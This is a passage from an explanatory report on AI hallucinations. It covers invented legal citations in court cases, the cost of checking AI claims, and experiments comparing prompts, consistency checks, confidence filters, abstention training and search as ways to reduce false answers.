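Robert reports that the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because cases reach the list late. The four figures account for 1,390 of the list's 2,334 cases, so 944 date from before 2026. Yet the list had only 719 cases when Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) appeared in January. Charlotin must have added about 225 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will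 probably grow in the same way.

Cases of AI-hallucinated citations have not fallen in Britain so far. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a separate tracker, had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September 3 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

Nobody has shown that sanctions reduced the number of cases. The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. The fine was reported worldwide, but cases multiplied for more than two years afterwards, though they might have multiplied faster without it. Penalties have also been uneven. The lawyer in *LeTennier* paid $5,000 for the fake citations and Brinsa's lawyer paid $2,500, while a US appeals court only reminded another lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge called for sanctions (UIC Law Library,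 *Oozing Into the Courts*). Above all, most cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). They have no law license to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*.

Court rules are too new and varied to evaluate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A proposal in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) would require them to attach copies of unpublished cases, which would force them to look for the source, although the lawyers in *Mata* did produce copies of fake cases. Another proposal in the same newsletter is to report AI sanctions centrally, which would give researchers better data. They could then compare changes in courts that adopt a rule with changes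 in courts that have none, which would help separate the rule's effect from that of better models.

Charlotin told Robert that there are not many cases, all things considered. That is true relative to the millions of lawsuits filed each year, but the count includes only errors that someone caught. Many errors can go unnoticed in scientific papers, where readers have less reason to look for them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references, which conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

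### What checking costs

Suppose a model writes a report with 100 claims, 5 of them false, and each claim takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes five hours. Now suppose the product flags 20 claims as doubtful, including 4 of the 5 false ones.

| Claims checked | Time | False claims found | Time per false claim found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 hours | 5 | 1 hour |
| 20 chosen at random | 1 hour | 1 on average | 1 hour |
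| The 20 flagged | 1 hour | 4 | 15 minutes |
| The 80 not flagged | 4 hours | 1 | 4 hours |

Checking only the flagged claims saves four hours but misses one error. Checking the other 80 claims is worthwhile only if that error would hurt the user more than losing four hours would. An error in a court filing could do that much harm, but one in a blog post probably wouldn't.

Flags this accurate are plausible. If the activation probe that Obeso and colleagues built worked as well on whole claims as on names and dates, then at the setting described earlier it would flag about 13 of the 100 claims, including three or four of the false ones. Three minutes per check may be optimistic, because the graduate students who checked claims for HalluHard needed about five. At that pace, checking all 100 claims takes more than eight hours, and checking only the 20 flagged claims in the example takes 1 hour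 40 minutes.

The table's figures also hold only if people recognize every false claim they check, however tired they are. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judged news items without looking anything up, and after about 30 items their accuracy fell and they increasingly called items fake. Someone who does look things up is still unlikely to check the 90th claim in a report as carefully as the first. A short list of flagged claims avoids some of this problem, but people may treat the unflagged claims as verified, when one in 80 is still false.

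### Who should do the checking

Asking users to check answers can look like an excuse for selling an unreliable product. The company saves money, while the customer either spends hours checking or suffers from the errors. Courts have had some sympathy with this objection. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

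Users should decide how much to check, since only they know the stakes. The same question can come from a quiz writer or from a parent with a sick child. But the company shouldn't leave users checks that it could do with less work. If 1,000 customers each spend three minutes checking the same refund rule, they spend 50 hours on something the company could have checked once. Checking centrally doesn't save time in this way for claims in a one-off report, but even there only the company can build links and flags into the product.

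Users may also know the stakes but lack the means to check AI's answers. People who represent themselves in court know what they stand to lose, yet they account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database. Many of them use AI because they can't get a lawyer, so they have no expert to ask. Free tools that check AI's legal work against real court records, such as those Hicks describes, would probably help them more than another warning.

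## Experiments that compare the layers directly

The best evidence about which layer reduces hallucinations more comes from a few experiments that apply two or more interventions to the same model and the same questions. Most published percentages can't be compared directly. For example, a cautionary line in the prompt reduced GPT-5's errors on invented medical details by a larger share than web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's errors on HalluHard. But the two results come from different models, questions and definitions of an error, and neither shows how many right answers users lost, so they don't justify replacing search with a better prompt.

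### What has to match

A fair comparison uses the same model, questions and definition of an error, and a similar answer rate. Researchers most often neglect the answer rate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but the second answers 72% of all questions correctly, against about 5% for the first. Neither the error rate nor the accuracy shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

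Zong and colleagues give a real example from GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. With no special instruction, the model answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When it was told it could say "I don't know", only 22% of its answers were wrong, but it answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. A filter on the model's stated confidence let through 56% of the answers, of which 32% were wrong. The permission seems to do better than the filter only because it resulted in about half as many answers.

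Researchers can also compare methods at different answer rates if they instead assign a fixed harm to each wrong answer. A net score does this by setting penalties for both errors and lost answers. The resulting ranking holds only for those penalties.

### An instruction and a consistency check on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues took the second approach in the largest experiment of this kind. In February 2026 they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using default settings. They ran each question with and without a stated scoring rule, and with and without a consistency check. For the check, the model answered twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

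Kalai and colleagues designed the experiment to show how scoring rules affect whether the check is worth using, but it also works as a two-by-two comparison of an instruction and a check. The table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point. In the instruction, the researchers told the model that abstaining earned half the credit of a right answer, which creates the same 50% threshold.

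| Model | Neither | Instruction | Check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Both interventions helped every model. On average, the instruction alone added about 0.11, the check alone about 0.15 and the two together about 0.18. If the effects were additive, the combination would have added about 0.25, so the two must often prevent the same errors. Once the check was in place, the instruction added only 0.02 to 0.05, so a builder who already runs a check has less to gain from rewording the prompt, at least for questions like these.

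The choice of model mattered more than either the instructions or the checks. Gemini with neither scored higher than any other model with both. Kalai and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to compare models, and most of Gemini's lead comes from its greater knowledge of the answers, which instructions and checks did not make up for in the other models.

The check lowered plain accuracy for all four models. The published scores with no penalty and with a one-point penalty are enough to work out the shares of right and wrong answers when the question did not mention scoring:

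| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, check | Wrong, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check prevented about four wrong answers from GPT-5 for each right answer it lost, but only about two from Gemini. It is worth using on all four models if the harm of a wrong answer is somewhat more than half the benefit of a right one.

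Overconfidence left all four models below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even with the rule stated. The check would raise their scores, but not always above zero. Based on the shares in the table, a penalty of 3 would give Gemini about 0.34 and GPT-5 about zero, and the other two would still score below zero. At a penalty of 9, all four would do worse than a program that always abstained.

An open rubric is both a scoring rule and a prompt, and the experiment separates the two. Changing the penalty without telling the model lowers GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.05, although its answers stay the same. Stating the penalty in the prompt then raises the score to 0.18. The "instruction" column is therefore evidence about prompting, not about what would happen if laboratories adopted the scoring rule.

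The paper reports that with an open rubric the check helped at every penalty, including zero. The check worked differently at zero, where the prompt told the model never to abstain. The model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. A second attempt can therefore be useful, but this version of the check doesn't prevent hallucinations by having the model abstain.

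The check requires three model calls for every answer, because the model answers twice and then compares the results. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list costs of $154 for Opus 4.5 and $950 for Grok 4. That is roughly 0.7 to 4.4 cents per check, with each question checked in five versions. The notes also list GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the GPT-5 row.

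### When the instruction did better than the check

Hintsanen (2026) ran a similar two-by-two test in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* and got a very different result. Most of the 50 questions came with a short text. Ten could be answered from the text. The other 40 had missing information, conflicting sources, a related text without the answer, or a demand for a confident reply to an unanswerable question. Hintsanen counted an answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained.

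The instruction told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The check, which Hintsanen calls a gate, computed

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

and withheld the answer if *S* was above 0.55. *A* is the agreement among three answers, *P* the overlap between answers to the original question and a rephrased one, and *C* the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text.

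| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction alone nearly matched the full system. Adding the gate prevented one more hallucination in 50 questions from GPT-3.5-turbo and none from the other two models, although the full system needs about 22 calls per question. The gate failed mainly on conflicting sources, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered seven times in ten. They kept using the same source, so their answers were consistent and the words in them appeared in the text.

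The instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate declined none. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-abstention, but one case in ten is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

A second test shows that the gate is strict, but not that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Hintsanen put 100 questions to the models with no text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. The instruction made both GPT-4o models abstain every time but GPT-3.5-turbo only 62% of the time, and the gate brought all three to at least 98%. These results look stronger than the first test's, but *C* is always zero without a text, so an answer could pass only if *A* and *P* added up to at least 1.35 out of 2.

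Hintsanen's results probably differ from Kalai and colleagues' because Hintsanen's models could usually check a supplied text, whereas SimpleQA tests memory. Hintsanen's models are also old, and the questions were written to produce particular failures, so neither the 0% nor the 10% is a good forecast of how a product would perform.

### Who applies the threshold

Once a model has stated its confidence, either the model or a program outside it can decide whether that confidence is high enough to answer. Wang and colleagues tested both. Adding a sentence that told models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer barely changed how often they abstained. A short program that applied the correct threshold to the same kind of stated confidence raised their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, as described earlier.

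More elaborate prompts can do better. Zong and colleagues' full prompt asked for a confidence rating, stated the points for each outcome, and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. They compared it with a filter on stated confidence at the same answer rate. When GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, the filter did slightly better, with 32% of answers wrong against 36% with the prompt. The prompt did better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. Simply permitting Llama to abstain was useless, because it then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

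So whether a prompt or a filter works better depends on the model. A filter is easier to control in practice, because the builder can move its cutoff and know roughly what the answer rate will be, whereas a change in a prompt's wording can have almost no effect or make the model stop answering.

### Training a model to abstain, or filtering a model trained for accuracy

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) make the most careful comparison between development and deployment. They ask whether developers should train a model to abstain, or train it only to be accurate and leave abstention to a confidence filter. They call the second approach "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select" (TAPS).

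They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions, which the models answered from memory. For each combination of model and question set, they trained versions of the model on the same data with R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues' three-outcome reward, and Zeng and colleagues' UCPO. For TAPS, they rewarded only right answers and then scored each answer's confidence. To match the answer rates, they counted how many questions an abstention-trained model had answered and kept the same number of TAPS's most confident answers.

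The table shows the average share of those answers that were wrong. The filter is a probe on the model's internal activity.

| Answer rate set by | Abstention training | Filter on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Three-outcome reward (abstaining earns 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A filter on the original model beat two of the three training methods. Wei and colleagues' method beat that filter but not TAPS. Across three versions of their reward, TAPS's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. That lead came entirely from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, on which TAPS's error rate was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, the two approaches tied on average.

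Zhang and colleagues also worked out why the three-outcome reward beat a filter on the original model. At an answer rate *c*, the share of given answers that are wrong is

*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis,

where *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

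On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the original Qwen2.5 7B model, for example, gets about 398 of every 1,000 questions wrong. The trained model answers 727 and declines 273, of which 235 would have been wrong. It also corrects a net 45 answers, which leaves 118 wrong, or 16% of those it gives. A semantic entropy filter on the original model, set to the same answer rate, withholds 237 wrong answers but corrects none, which leaves 161 wrong, or 22%.

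The filter was therefore just as good at choosing which answers to withhold, and the trained model did better because it could answer more questions correctly. The same held on average across the nine combinations of model and question set. About 84% of the answers that the trained models withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy and 59% for a simple filter on word probabilities. A fall in hallucinations after abstention training is thus weak evidence that a model has learned when to abstain, unless researchers also compare the model with a good filter.

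TAPS has drawbacks that the averages don't show. Its probe needs access to the model's internals and was trained on labeled answers to questions from the same set as the test. Accuracy training also weakened some of the other confidence scores, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. In a related result, Wei and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over more of Llama's answers steadily reduced its errors before training, but helped much less after training that rewarded only correctness. A builder should therefore refit and retest a filter whenever the laboratory releases a new version of the model.

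The two approaches also protect different people. Abstention training applies to everyone who uses the model, but the model's answer rate is then hard to adjust. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a filter added afterwards could only lower that rate, because the model had produced no answer to the questions it declined. TAPS lets developers choose a cutoff for each product, but its first stage trains the model to answer every question, so anyone who uses that model without the filter gets all of its guesses.

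Zhang and colleagues have not tested larger models, long answers or questions answered with search. Their result is good reason to compare abstention training with a filtered model, but less reason to abandon the training.

### Training and search together

Wei and colleagues' tests with and without search results provide another two-by-two comparison, of training and retrieval. The figures are average percentages of right and wrong answers across four sets of questions.

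| | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32 / 53 | 23 / 61 |
| Search results | 38 / 54 | 39 / 47 |
| Abstention training | 31 / 21 | 19 / 13 |
| Both | 44 / 19 | 38 / 15 |

Training prevented most of the wrong answers and search supplied most of the additional right ones, so neither could have replaced the other. For Llama, search alone hardly changed the number of wrong answers, partly because the model used the results to attempt questions it had previously declined. After abstention training, the same kind of search results raised the share of right answers by 13 percentage points without adding wrong ones.

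The answer rates differ from row to row, so this is not a fair comparison. The search was also weak. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the untrained Llama got only 12.5% right with search results. Search would probably have prevented more errors than training if the answers had been easy to find, as they are for SimpleQA.

Retrieval also depends on the user's wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gave models passages from Wikipedia and found that paraphrasing a question often led the search program to return different documents. Models had previously got many questions wrong in every wording, but with the passages they got those questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. A company that tests its search with only one phrasing of each question may therefore overestimate the search's reliability.

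### Can variation show whether the prompt or the model is to blame?

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to divide responsibility between prompts and models with two measures. Prompt sensitivity is how far a model's hallucination rate moves, on average, as the prompt changes:

PS = (1/*n*) Σ |*H_i* − *H̄*|,

where *H_i* is the rate under prompt *i* and *H̄* is the model's average over *n* prompts. If five prompts gave rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, the average would be 30% and the prompt sensitivity 0.06. Model variability is the same calculation with the prompt fixed and the model changing:

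MV = (1/*m*) Σ |*H_j* − *H̄*|,

where *H_j* is now the rate of model *j*, and *H̄* the average over *m* models.

One study tested five open models, including Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 67B, with five kinds of prompt. It split the results at the median scores, which were 0.079 for prompt sensitivity and 0.057 for model variability. Llama 2 was classified as "prompt-dominant" because it scored 0.091 for prompt sensitivity and 0.045 for model variability. DeepSeek's scores were 0.060 and 0.080, which made it "model-dominant".

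These labels are less objective than they look, because a median always puts some models on the high side, even if all of them barely respond to the prompt. Mistral's scores, 0.078 and 0.053, are below both medians, which makes it "unclassified" under the paper's rule, but the paper calls it "mixed-origin". The second formula gives one number for each prompt, while the paper reports one for each model and doesn't explain how it calculated that number. The paper also reports hallucination rates for GPT-4, although its limitations section says the researchers did not evaluate that model.

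The main problem is that variation does not establish cause, and better arithmetic would not solve it. One prompt asked about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva". If a model agrees, the wording triggered the error, but a better-trained model would have replied that the capital is Bern. The mistake requires both the prompt and the training, so there is no correct way to assign each a share of it.

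The measured effects of prompts and models also depend on which ones researchers test. In Anh-Hoang and colleagues' experiment, average hallucination rates ranged from 18% with step-by-step prompts to 38% with vague or misleading ones, but only from 23% to 31% across the five models. The experiment included a prompt designed to cause errors and left out the most cautious and most accurate current models. On AA-Omniscience, where every model received the same instruction, hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 59%. With gentler prompts and a wider choice of models, Anh-Hoang and colleagues could easily have found that the model mattered more than the wording.

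Builders can still use prompt sensitivity for the narrower purpose of deciding whether to keep working on a prompt. If a product's error rate changes a lot between reasonable wordings, the builder should test several, because choosing a better one is an easy improvement. More time spent on the prompt will probably be wasted if the rate hardly changes.

### The interventions side by side

The table lists the main interventions and the strongest evidence for each. The figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the interventions.

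| Intervention | What it changes | Best evidence | Cost | Who benefits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development: more or better pretraining data | Which facts the model knows | A proof about one-off facts, and tests on small models | Very high | Everyone who uses the model | Post-training, to make the model abstain on the rest |
| Development: benchmarks that penalize errors | Which versions of a model score best | Net score reverses the ranking of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini; nobody has measured the effect on a laboratory's decisions | Little money, but testers must agree on penalties | Everyone, if laboratories respond | Laboratories that select or train models by the score |
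| Development: rewards for abstaining | When the model abstains | Wei and colleagues: wrong answers fell from 53% to 21% of questions for one small model | A training run, some right answers and a risk that the model stops answering | Everyone who uses the model | An accurate grader and a suitable mix of questions |
| Deployment: search | Which facts the model can read | HalluHard: average rate fell from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 | About a cent or more per reply, and a delay | The product's users | A findable source, and a model that notices when the answer is missing |
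| Deployment: consistency check | Which answers users see | Kalai and colleagues: net score rose by 0.07 to 0.23 on four frontier models | Three calls instead of one, and 3 to 13 points of accuracy | The product's users | Errors that vary from one attempt to the next |
| Deployment: confidence filter | Which answers users see, with an adjustable cutoff | Zhang and colleagues: matched or beat abstention training on small models | Labeled answers, and access to the model's internals for a probe | The product's users | An accurate model, and a filter refitted to each new version |
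| Deployment or use: an instruction | Whether the model abstains or questions a premise | Kalai and colleagues: net score rose by 0.03 to 0.20 on the same four models | Almost no money, but sometimes many right answers | People whose conversations include it | How the model's training taught it to respond |
| Use: checking the answer | Whether anyone acts on a false claim | Links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones | Minutes per claim | The person who checks, and anyone who relies on that person's work | Sources and flags that the product supplies |
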